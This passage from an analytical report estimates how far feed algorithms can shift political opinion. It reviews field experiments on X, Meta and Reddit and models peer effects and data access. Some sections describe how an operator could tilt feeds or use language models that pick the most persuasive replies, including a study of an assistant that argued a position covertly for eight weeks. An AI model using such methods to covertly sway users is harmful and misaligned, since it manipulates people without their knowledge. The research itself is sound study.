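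Other choices also make the gap hard to interpret. Berjawi and colleagues used the validation period to select the best settings for every model, so the errors don't come from a fully independent test. They also left out the no-change baseline that was so hard to beat in the European survey. Two of their classical results should match that baseline, because the Hegselmann–Krause and Deffuant rules both leave every opinion unchanged when the threshold is zero. The two errors on the election data should therefore be identical, but they are reported as 0.371 and 0.450. Anyone relying on the size of the improvement should first check how the classical models were run.

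The twins also predicted the emotional tone of tweets, which Berjawi and colleagues used as a stand-in for opinion. An angry tweet defending vaccines would count as negative. Because Mistral-7B came out in 2023, its training text may have described how both events unfolded.

Their estimates of stubbornness would be misleading in the working equation because they measure self-weight, the weight of a user's current opinion in their next one, rather than the pull of an innate opinion. A high self-weight means that the user changes slowly, but it doesn't determine how far they could eventually move.

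### Values to use for a and b

Neither a nor b has a defensible measured range among a platform's users. The extremes are unlikely for a whole population. If everyone had a = 1, nobody would respond to anyone, but participants in experiments do respond to one another. If everyone had a = 0, lasting disagreement would be much rarer than it is. The evidence does not favour any particular value in between.

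The uncertainty has a large effect on the answer. With a feed weight of 0.05, the pull falls from 0.50 to 0.05 as *a* rises from 0.05 to 0.90. An assessor should calculate results across this range and label the values as assumptions. The peer weight *b* is whatever remains after *a* and the feed weight.

The best way to narrow the range is to change people's feeds at random and measure how far their opinions move. Random assignment keeps the effects of homophily and shared news from being mistaken for an effect of the feed. If the experiment also lasts long enough for opinions to settle, researchers can infer the ratio of c to a from the size of the shift, without measuring either weight separately.

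## What experiments on live feeds have found

Since 2020, several research teams have changed the feeds of randomly chosen participants and then surveyed their political views. The largest effect on those views was 0.12 standard deviations, and several experiments detected no effect. If answers form a bell curve, a shift of that size would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile.

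### Turning X's algorithm on and off

That largest effect comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, a 2026 *Nature* article by Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues. In 2023, X users could choose between the algorithmic For You tab and the Following tab, which showed posts from followed accounts in chronological order. The researchers worked without X's help. They used the survey company YouGov to recruit US users who were on X at least several times a month, randomly assigned each one to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people finished.

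This design contains two experiments. Before the study began, 1,206 participants (24%) were using the chronological feed and 3,759 (76%) the algorithmic one. Comparing those who switched with those who stayed shows the effect of turning the algorithm on in the first group and of turning it off in the second. The table gives both effects in standard deviations, with positive political figures meaning a more conservative position.

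| Outcome | Algorithm turned on | Algorithm turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| All policy and news questions combined | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one. Turning the algorithm on or off changed neither this gap nor which party people identified with. The effect of turning it on has a 95% interval of 0.04 to 0.21 on the combined index of political attitudes, so the true effect could be anywhere from a third of the estimate to nearly twice the estimate. None of the effects of turning it off is statistically significant.

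People who turned the algorithm on were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations of Trump unacceptable. The shift seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, although the sample is too small to be sure.

The algorithmic feed contained only slightly more conservative posts than the chronological one. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts they would see in each feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while liberal posts made up 33.0% and 32.0%. The algorithm changed the sources of posts more than their politics. Posts by news organizations made up 11.3% of the algorithmic feed, compared with 26.7% of the chronological one, and posts by political activists made up 27.3%, compared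 with 21.5%.

This result can't be scaled up in proportion. If an extra three conservative posts in every hundred moved people by 0.12 standard deviations, a feed of only conservative posts would move them by more than three standard deviations, which is not believable. Either the kind of account matters more than the share of posts on each side, or chance made the estimate too high.

### Why turning it off changed nothing

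Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to whom people followed. Among the 2,387 participants whose accounts they could examine, those who turned the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially conservative activists. About 12% of them followed at least one conservative account by the end, compared with 8% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Because of these follows, the share of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological tab would have been 9 percentage points higher after seven weeks with the algorithm.

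In the working equation, the algorithm had changed both the influence network, W, and the stance shown, u. Turning the algorithm off resets u but leaves the new follows in place. People who had used the algorithmic feed for years before the experiment had presumably already made such follows, so they kept seeing much the same politics after it was turned off. Some opinion models explain how a shift outlasts its cause by jumps between stable states, but lasting follows are a more ordinary explanation.

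The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly. It never turned the algorithm on and then off again for the same people, so persistence is inferred from two different groups. Only about one person in 27 started following a conservative account because of the algorithm, which looks too small a change to account for the whole initial shift. New follows therefore better explain why an effect might last than how it began. The same asymmetry would also appear if long exposure had changed people's innate opinions.

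Another possibility is that the two groups respond differently. X makes the algorithmic feed the default, so anyone on the chronological feed had chosen it. These users were slightly older, more educated and more likely to use X for serious news. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but it could not account for traits the survey did not measure, such as a desire for control.

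The result also comes from one platform over one summer. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi attributes the shift to the amplification of engaging posts, which happened to be conservative in that setting. Ranking for engagement could move users in another country the other way. The effect on engagement may also depend on timing. In the model in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), a chronological feed lowers engagement on average but raises it in about a third of the months.

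### The null results from Meta

Before the X experiment, the best evidence suggested that feed algorithms had no effect on political attitudes. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, replaced some consenting users' feeds with chronological ones for three months. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports that these users spent much less time on the platforms. On both platforms, they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw more content from moderate friends and less uncivil content. Yet their issue positions, affective polarization and political knowledge did not change detectably.

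UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* describes two other experiments from the same project that also lasted three months. One removed reshared posts from users' feeds, and the other showed users less content from like-minded sources. Neither had a significant effect on polarization, ideological extremity or views of the candidates.

These results are compatible with the ones from X. Meta's chronological-feed experiment only removed an algorithm, which had no effect on X either. On both platforms, switching between an algorithmic and a chronological feed barely changed affective polarization. The effects on X were on views about current events and policy priorities, which are probably easier to shift than feelings about a party.

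Differences between the platforms may matter too. X's algorithm showed more political content than a chronological feed, while Meta's algorithms showed less. The Meta experiment also ran in the last months of the 2020 campaign, when most Americans had probably already made up their minds. Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's news feed during the experiment, so the comparison group did not have Facebook's normal algorithm.

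No experiment has turned Meta's algorithm on for people who had not been using it. Without one, an assessor cannot tell whether Meta's feeds had already shaped their users or never had much influence. Experiments in which people leave a platform altogether come closest to an answer, because leaving also removes the accounts they follow. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024) studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, some of whom deactivated their accounts for six weeks. Leaving Facebook may have reduced net votes for Trump, but the effect did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

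### Reranking hostile posts

A browser extension lets researchers test feeds that no platform offers. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used one to rerank the For You feeds of 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024. *Science* published the work in 2025. A language model scored each political post on eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices. Posts with at least four of these signs counted as hostile, and they made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

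Participants used unaltered feeds for three days, then spent a week in one of two parallel trials, each with its own control group. One trial moved hostile posts far down the feed. The other added hostile posts that matched the user's politics. Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

| | Hostile posts pushed down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
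| People in the trial | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure | −91% | +23% |
| Change in warmth, survey after the trial | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Change in warmth, questions inside the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Change in anger, on a 100-point scale inside the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |

A two-degree change roughly equals three years of cooling in Americans' feelings towards the other party. However, the 95% intervals for both survey results come close to zero, and the changes in emotion had disappeared by the final survey.

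A 23% increase in hostile posts cooled feelings about as much as a 91% cut warmed them. If feelings responded in proportion to exposure, the increase would have cooled them by only about 0.5 degrees. That remains possible, because the interval for the increase runs from 0.2 to 4.8 degrees. Still, an operator who wants to worsen relations between two sides may need to add only a few posts.

About 74% of participants also noticed no effect of the reranking on their experience of X, and others guessed at changes that the researchers had not made. Visits, reposts and likes did not change significantly. Users cannot resist a push they cannot detect, which weakens the protection predicted by models in which users react against the feed.

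Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested reranking for much longer. From September 2024 to February 2025, they altered the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of desktop users in the United States. They assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' normal ranking or to one of five alternatives:

- Uprank Bridging promoted posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
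- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic did the same and also demoted insults and moral outrage.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaced political posts with ones in which liberals took typically conservative positions, or the reverse.
- Diverse Approval replaced posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
- Add News inserted stories from 95 credible news sources across the political spectrum.

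On average, the five alternatives lowered an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one narrowed by 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt cooler towards their own. "Add News" and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" had the largest effects, at 0.044 and 0.042 standard deviations, and were the only two with individually significant effects. Measures of empathy, news knowledge and support for partisan violence did not change.

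The experiment lasted about 25 times as long as the week of reranking on X, and its effect was no larger. This is some evidence that the effect of a constant push does not keep growing over a few months. Stray and colleagues suspect that participants had reached a new equilibrium, because users typically take about three months to adjust to a change in ranking. But the comparison is loose, because the feeds differed and the extension could not change what people saw on their phones, where most social media use takes place.

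Engagement did not fall much either. The alternative feeds reduced daily use by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 minutes on Reddit, and increased it by 0.32 minutes on X, though participants reported slightly worse experiences. An operator could apparently pursue a goal other than engagement without losing much of its audience, at least with changes this mild.

### No feed here was built to persuade

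None of these feeds was designed to find the sequence of posts that would win the most people over to one side of a policy question. The platforms' own algorithms rank for engagement, and a chronological feed doesn't optimize for anything. Stray and colleagues wanted to reduce hostility between parties. Piccardi and colleagues tried to move feelings in both directions, but only by changing the amount of one type of post.

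Ranking for engagement can work against persuasion. Petrova (2026), in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values*, describes research that found X's feed favoured posts that clashed with users' values, apparently because users replied to argue with them. A persuader would have no reason to show people posts merely because they provoke arguments.

An operator trying to shift opinion could at least copy X's 2023 feed, so the effects researchers have measured are closer to a minimum than a maximum for what it could do to similar opinions. It could also tilt the feed by far more than three posts in a hundred and keep the tilt for years. No one knows how much more this would shift opinion, and a stronger tilt would be easier to notice.

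A platform-wide change would also affect the people who write the posts. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that these people learn from the ranking what spreads, which gradually changes the posts available to everyone. An experiment on a few thousand scattered users doesn't change that supply, and it also misses most of the influence users would have on one another if everyone's feed changed.

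A post's rank seems to affect how much attention it gets, but not how convincing it is. In *The Ranking Effect* (2025), Chan, Saha and colleagues showed 585 people screenshots of Reddit's feed of popular posts, with the same posts in different orders. The odds that someone would choose to read a post were about 40% lower when it was moved from the top to between sixth and tenth place. The move did not change how relevant, trustworthy or well made people thought the post was. In the working equation, ranking therefore acts mainly on the stance people see, u, while the feed weight, c, depends more on the posts and who wrote them.

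### Asking, paying and showing

If lasting influence depends on new follows, it also depends on how easily a platform can get users to follow new accounts. Simply asking them does not seem to work. Kurek, Budak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow Nudges without Budges*, bought adverts on X aimed at followers of five accounts that had spread health misinformation. The adverts asked them to follow either the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (the US public health agency) or Those Nerdy Girls (a group of scientists who explain health research).

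X showed the adverts 28,582 times, and people clicked 1.04% of the time. The researchers could count follows only for the account Those Nerdy Girls, which gained three followers from 14,471 showings. At that rate, adding the 2,110 or so links that reversed the majority in the network of political blogs would take about ten million suggestions.

That comparison is harsh, because the adverts promoted health authorities to people who had reasons to distrust them. X's algorithm, which showed people posts from new accounts for weeks and let them decide whom to follow, had more success. An assessor should therefore treat responses to a prompt and responses to repeated exposure as separate quantities.

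Paying people to follow social media creators works better than asking them to. For *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), Chmel, Kim and colleagues recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 who used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. Between August and December 2024, they encouraged some participants to follow five progressive-minded creators. Some of these creators mostly covered politics, while others mostly made videos about subjects like food or fashion and only occasionally discussed policy. A comparison group followed creators who almost never mentioned politics, and another group followed nobody new.

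A recommendation alone had only a modest effect on viewing. The main results come from participants who could earn $20 for each of nine quizzes about the creators' non-political videos. They watched 11 to 15 videos per creator, or roughly 55 to 75 in total. By the election, people assigned to either kind of progressive creator were about 0.1 standard deviations more liberal on policy than people assigned to non-political ones. When choosing where to donate in January, they also favoured liberal causes over conservative ones by about 10 percentage points more than the non-political group did. Turnout did not change.

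Part of the gap in policy views exists because the comparison group, who followed non-political creators, became more conservative. This probably happened because the quizzes led them to spend more time on social media while right-leaning content was doing well there. The shift fits the result from X.

The creators who seldom discussed politics had slightly larger effects on policy views than the political ones. Participants found these less political creators more informative and trustworthy. Followers who felt closest to their assigned creators also changed their views most. An operator who raises the prominence of trusted accounts may therefore shift opinion more than one who fills a feed with campaign material. But trust takes months to build, and ranking alone cannot create it.

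### What appears below and between the posts

A platform also decides which comments people see first under a post. In *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, Donati and Song (2026) tested the effect of comments using posts for Color of Change, a US racial justice organization. About a million Facebook users saw the same posts with no comments, two supportive comments, two opposing comments, or one of each. Real users had written all the comments in reply to an earlier run of the posts.

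Compared with no comments, opposing comments increased reactions, comments and shares by about 43% and link clicks by 15%. Supportive comments had little effect. The absolute increases were small, because only about one user in 200 interacted with a post that had no comments.

The Facebook experiment did not measure opinion, so the researchers ran a survey experiment with similar posts and comments. Opposing comments made people's attitudes less progressive and cut donations to the organization by 7.2%. Because these comments also made posts more engaging, a feed that ranks for engagement would tend to spread posts with the comments that hurt their cause. An assessment of what a feed shows should include the order of comments, because two comments can partly offset the influence of the post above them.

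Political adverts seem to do much less. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) studied 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users in the six weeks before the 2020 election. For a random subset, Meta replaced all political adverts with non-political ones. This had no detectable effect on knowledge, polarization, turnout or views of the candidates. The estimates rule out an effect on Trump's favourability of more than 0.024 standard deviations, a fifth of the shift that turning on X's algorithm produced.

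Paid messages may still be able to persuade people. The average Facebook user in the comparison group saw 23 political adverts a week, and half saw nine or fewer. Among adverts for the presidential race, 46% were for fundraising and only 26% for persuasion. Campaigns showed most of their adverts to their own supporters, so even very convincing ones would have achieved little. Each party's adverts may also have offset the other's where the same people saw both.

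### When the optimizer can write as well as rank

A feed that only ranks posts is limited to what people have already written. Piccardi and colleagues, for instance, had to take the hostile posts they added from other participants' feeds. An operator with a language model could write a post with any stance for any user. In models where people ignore distant views, the posts that work best are slightly closer to the operator's goal than the user's current opinion is, and the operator could write those too. It could also try many versions of a post and keep the ones that change minds.

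In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how persuasive text written by language models can be. They had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for an average of nine minutes. Models told only to be persuasive moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, while models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 points.

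People mostly read a feed rather than converse with it, so the study's results for participants who only read a 200-word message written by a model are more relevant. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with one model and 52% more persuasive with another, which implies that the message alone had an effect of about 7 points. One month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

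The same study contains the closest thing to a feed that optimizes for changing opinions. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change the listener's mind. At every turn, the system wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the largest predicted effect. A feed ranks posts in the same way, but by predicted engagement instead of predicted change of opinion.

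The method raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely downloadable model from about 6 points to about 9. It added an average of only 0.6 points for the leading commercial models of the time, possibly because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice between them to matter much. Tailoring the argument to the individual added 0.4 points on average and never more than 1. This suggests that detailed knowledge of each user helps a persuader less than good arguments do. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

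AI models have since proved more persuasive than top human debaters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with several groups of people, including 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. This advantage came from the amount of text AI wrote, about 294 words per reply compared with the debaters' 54.

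When the researchers made AI write at human length and speed, it was only as persuasive as debaters who had since received coaching. The debaters' effect was 9.7 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary people. A short post can't hold many facts, so an AI-written feed would probably lose the advantage AI has over experts. But it might still make every post as persuasive as an expert's, which could double the effect of posts by ordinary users. In the working equation, better writing raises the feed weight, c.

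Many platforms now include a chatbot, so they can also offer conversation. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* describes an experiment with more than 2,000 Americans in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. That was about four times the average effect of traditional political adverts tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. However, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). They had also agreed to pay attention to politics for several minutes, which few people do when they open an app.

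Persuasion is much weaker without that attention. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment in which an assistant subtly argued a position on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, while people used it for ordinary tasks. The researchers chose basic income partly because it would come up naturally in many conversations, which gave the assistant opportunities to argue its position, but the effects were modest even after eight weeks. By contrast, a single open conversation with an AI moved 1,406 survey participants by 0.36 standard deviations, three times the effect of X's algorithm. A feed that slips AI-written posts in among jokes, sport and friends' news is more like the hidden assistant than the open conversation, so an assessor should not use the conversation figures to estimate the effect of such posts.

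## Working out an estimate for a platform

The experiments on live feeds changed what a few thousand scattered people saw. When a platform changes everyone's feed, users also hear from friends whose opinions have shifted, so an estimate for a whole platform has to add this influence to the effect the experiments measured.

### Why a test on individuals can miss most of the effect

Suppose a new feed directly raises each user's opinion by 1 point, and everyone has a peer weight of 0.5. If all users get the feed, influence between friends doubles this to 2 points. Suppose the platform first tests the feed on a random tenth of its users. Friends then add 0.1 points to everyone's opinion. Users with the new feed rise by 1.1 points and the others by 0.1, so the difference is 1 point, or half the full effect. If nine tenths of users get the feed, the figures are 1.9 and 0.9, and the difference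 is still 1.

*Network Effects in Randomized Experiments* (Trencséni, 2026) simulates such tests on artificial networks of up to a billion users. Its model describes how much people post when their friends post more, rather than what they think, but the equation has the same form. Where people had similar numbers of friends, the test captured about half of the full effect when the peer effect was 0.5 and a tenth when it was 0.9. Running the test longer didn't help, because the difference between the groups settled within a few rounds while the full effect was still growing. A test can also miss most of the effect if the change adds links between users, as X's algorithm did when it led people to follow new accounts.

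*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a US experiment in which Facebook let users share that they had voted and see how many others had done the same. This produced 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 through users' friends. In the working equation, the friends' share of the extra votes would imply a peer weight, b, of 0.82. That figure is a poor guide to b for a political view, because voting is an action rather than an opinion and the message was about what other people had done.

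Another problem is that the feed may already have influenced the comparison group. Someone with a chronological feed still sees posts that friends found through the algorithm and reshared. Long-time users also keep the accounts and opinions they acquired under the algorithm. Bak-Coleman and colleagues liken experiments that take a feed away to asking long-time users of a language app to stop using it for a week. The users would forget very little, but it would be wrong to conclude that the app had taught them nothing.

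Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect these problems to make most measured effects too small, though they accept that some could be too large. Friends can also dampen a change, for example by arguing back. The working equation leaves this out, so its multiplier can only increase the direct effect.

### The estimate

The starting point is the effect of turning on X's algorithm for about seven weeks, which moved an index of political attitudes by 0.12 standard deviations. If this is the direct effect, the platform-wide shift is

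0.12 × 1/(1 − b)

where 1/(1 − b) is the peer multiplier from the pull formula. Since nobody has measured b on a platform, the table uses three values. It assumes that opinions follow a bell curve and that the population starts evenly split.

| Peer weight b | Multiplier | Shift, in standard deviations | Share on the feed's side | Share if only half the population uses the platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
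| 0.30 | 1.4 | 0.17 | 57% | 53% |
| 0.65 | 2.9 | 0.34 | 63% | 57% |
| 0.90 (stress test) | 10 | 1.2 | 88% | 69% |

With no peer influence, the feed's side would have 55%. In the middle case, the shift is large enough to reverse any majority smaller than 63 to 37.

The last row is a stress test that no measurement supports. It shows what would happen if people gave nine-tenths of their weight to their peers and only a tenth to everything else. The shift is also very sensitive to b in this range, rising from 0.8 standard deviations at b = 0.85 to 2.4 at b = 0.95.

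The X experiment's estimate is also very uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 0.04 to 0.21, which becomes 0.11 to 0.60 in the middle case. The feed's side would then have between 55% and 73% of users, or between 52% and 61% of a population in which only half the people use the platform. These ranges account only for sampling error, not for the uncertainty about b.

The last column of the table assumes that users listen only to other users and that everyone else is unaffected, but the two groups do talk to each other. If they mix evenly and have the same peer weight of 0.65, users move by 0.23 standard deviations and non-users by 0.11. The side the feed favors still ends up with about 57% of the whole population, because the shift among non-users roughly makes up for the smaller shift among users.

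### Which way the assumptions err

Most of the assumptions make the estimate too high. One is that opinions have had time to settle. With b at 0.65, 88% of the shift happens within five rounds of influence, but with b at 0.90 only 41% does. Nobody knows how long a round lasts, so the estimate could be much too high for a campaign of a few weeks.

The estimate also applies the same effect to everyone. In the X experiment, the effect appeared only among people who had been using the chronological feed, about a quarter of the participants. Gauthier and colleagues add that the effect is probably smaller for people who seldom use X. If only a quarter of users responded, the middle case would fall to 0.09 standard deviations and 53%. The estimate would also be smaller with any of the other measured effects, since 0.12 is the largest.

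The estimate also assumes that the feed pushes everyone in the same direction. On X, the shift seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, and people who already agree with the feed can move further without changing sides. The bell curve may also exaggerate the change in the majority, because a divided public has fewer people in the middle. If the population forms two equal camps, centred 0.9 standard deviations on either side of the midpoint, a shift of 0.34 standard deviations gives the feed's side 55%, compared with 63% under the bell curve.

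The estimate assumes that no rival launches a new campaign to counter the feed. The 0.12 already reflects the influence of the television channels, parties and other platforms active in 2023.

The estimate also counts some influence twice, because the peer weight in the working equation can include the weight people give to their own current opinion, which an experiment on individuals already captures. If a third of the 0.65 is self-weight, the multiplier is (1 − 0.65/3) / (1 − 0.65), or 2.2 instead of 2.9, and the shift is 0.27.

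The assumption that most clearly makes the estimate too low is that the feed isn't trying to change opinions. If a feed built to persuade doubled the direct effect to 0.24, the middle case would rise to 0.69 standard deviations and 75%, although no experiment has shown that a feed can do this. Imperfect compliance also makes the estimate too low, but by less. About 85% of participants said they had mostly or always stayed on their assigned feed, so the effect of using it may be nearer 0.14.

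The estimated direct effect of 0.12 standard deviations is larger than the model predicts. If the standard deviation of opinion is 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, the effect is 0.03. With the feed weight of 0.05 used in earlier examples, even switching from a balanced feed to one that fully supports one side would directly move people by only 0.025, and X's algorithm changed the political mix of posts far less than that. Either X's feed has a much larger weight, or the algorithm worked mainly by changing which accounts people saw, or the true effect is smaller than 0.12 standard deviations.

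### An experiment that would measure the peer weight

Researchers could measure b by dividing the network into clusters of people who interact mostly with one another, then randomly assigning a feed to each cluster as a whole, so that most of a treated user's friends are treated too. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) explains that this works best when links are dense within clusters and sparse between them.

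The researchers would also need to randomize some users individually. Let d be the effect in the individual trial, D the difference between treated and untreated clusters, and φ the share of peer attention that stays within a person's own cluster. If b counts only attention to other people, the working equation gives

D = d / (1 − bφ), so b = (1 − d/D) / φ

For example, if d is 0.12, D is 0.25 and φ is 0.8, then b is 0.65.

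Measuring b precisely would take a large experiment. If d and D each had a standard error of 0.02, about half that of the X estimate, the 95% interval for b would still run from roughly 0.4 to 0.9. Halving the standard error in the individual trial takes about four times as many people. The cluster trial would need even more, because people in the same cluster tend to resemble one another, so each adds less new information.

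Platforms already know how to run such trials. *Network experimentation at scale* (2020) describes experiments at Facebook that combined individual and cluster randomization and revealed effects that earlier tests on individuals had missed. According to the paper, many product changes probably don't need a cluster trial, because influence between users is too weak to matter. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that when platforms and academics worked together to study effects on society, the studies randomized individuals.

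A trial on X shows how hard it can be to find useful clusters. Jahani, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread*, studied 73,136 Nigerian users who had engaged with ethnic hate speech. They grouped the users into 4,253 clusters by who mentioned whom, and assigned each cluster to receive either video adverts from Nigerian celebrities or none. They then switched each person's assignment with probability 0.18, so that some people differed from most of their cluster. This let them separate the effect of a person's own adverts from that of their peers' adverts.

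Over 20 weeks, hate posts fell by 2.5% among users assigned to the adverts, fewer than half of whom received one. The researchers detected no effect of peers' adverts. Only 3.4% of the accounts that participants reposted belonged to other participants, and about 78% of the accounts they reposted changed from one month to the next. Ordinary users on X may have little lasting influence on one another, which would make b small, or the clusters may have left out the people who influence them.

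The adverts did have a collective effect in another way. Accounts with more of their audience assigned to the adverts lost more of the people who had been reposting their hate posts, including people outside the trial. Jahani and colleagues suspect that X's ranking algorithm showed the posts to fewer people once the posts attracted less engagement. The peer multiplier doesn't include feedback through the ranking algorithm, so even an accurate value of b would not capture every collective effect.

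### Features that change the estimate

An assessor can use the features below to adjust the estimate for a particular population. The evidence for most of these features comes from models.

| Feature | Effect on steerability | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| High stubbornness | Lowers it, since the pull is c/(a + c) | Proof within the model; small-group experiments support the model's form but give no values for a platform |
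| Open users clustered together | Raises it for long pushes, nearly fourfold in the two-group example | Calculation within the model |
| Heavy reliance on peers | Raises it by a factor of 1/(1 − b) if the feed reaches everyone | Proof and simulation; Facebook's turnout experiment found large peer effects, while the Nigerian trial detected none between participants |
| Many links per person | Makes full control from a few people easier but weakens each new follow; no effect on a uniform feed's pull if everyone has the same weights | Proofs and simulations |
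| Favourable opinions among central, stubborn people | Raises it, because new links and attention can spread their views | Simulations on small networks |
| Many people near 0.5 | Lets a small shift reverse the majority | Arithmetic and simulations |
| A population near a tipping point | May make a temporary push permanent | Simulations and argument; the lasting effect on X has simpler explanations |
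| Strong rival sources | Lower it; an equal and opposite rival cancels the push | Calculation within the model; a survey experiment in which opposing comments weakened a post's message |

The effect of link density depends on how people divide their attention. In Trencséni's main model, every additional friend adds influence, so hubs amplify a change and a growing network can become unstable. The working equation prevents this by dividing a fixed peer weight among everyone a person follows. An assessor should therefore not apply a peer effect measured per friend to people with many more friends.

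### What data outsiders can get

Replacing the invented values with measured ones would take several kinds of data:

- whom each user follows and how often those people's posts reach them, which give W;
- the posts that each version of the ranking shows to a sample of users, labelled by stance, which give u;
- repeated surveys of connected users, to track opinions and estimate stubbornness;
- trials on individuals and on clusters, to estimate b and c;
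- the share of the population that uses the platform, and the other sources those people rely on.

Outsiders used to collect some of this data through free tools, but X ended free research access to its data in 2023 and Meta closed its CrowdTangle tool in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). The main legal route is now the European Union's Digital Services Act, which applies its strictest rules to platforms that at least 10% of the EU population visits each month. These platforms must assess risks to civic discourse and elections, give researchers access to data, and offer at least one feed that isn't based on profiling (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Reddit joined the list of these platforms in August 2026.

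On paper, EU law lets researchers request much of the data an assessor needs. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) covers relationship networks, records of what individual users saw and did, data used to personalize recommendations, and the results of platforms' own tests. Results from past cluster trials could be especially valuable, but a test that measured only clicks would not be enough to estimate b for opinions. Researchers would still have to survey users themselves.

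To obtain data that isn't public, researchers must apply to a national regulator. For most large platforms, this is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. Its page *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists the conditions, which include belonging to a research organisation and being independent of commercial interests. An assessor at a private firm would probably need an academic partner.

So far, the route has produced little. It opened in October 2025, and the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports 49 applications by May 19, 2026. Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), which contains notes from a conference talk, reports that regulators had approved none of them by mid-September. Platforms' catalogues of their available data were also still superficial.

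Public data is easier to get but incomplete. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, compared the posts that test accounts saw during two elections with what Meta's and TikTok's research tools returned. Meta's minimum follower count alone excluded 49% of the Instagram posts. The tools also left out labels showing which posts the platform had demoted, which an assessor would need to work out the ranking's effect. X has agreed to give eligible researchers free access to public data and to drop the contract terms that forbid them to collect it themselves. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X has six months from July 2026 to do so, and an independent audit will follow.

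Platforms also publish their own risk assessments and audits, and *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a searchable library of them. These documents can help an assessor see which risks a platform has considered. They are weaker evidence that its safeguards work, since Bekavac and Palmieri report that auditors have mostly checked procedures.

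None of this access lets outsiders change a closed platform's ranking. On open platforms such as Bluesky, outside developers can build feeds for users, and *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers can use this to run experiments without the company's cooperation. A team could recruit groups of connected Bluesky users, assign some groups to a new feed, and survey everyone before and after. This would be a practical way to get a first measurement of b for opinions, though people on Bluesky may influence one another more or less than people on X or TikTok do.
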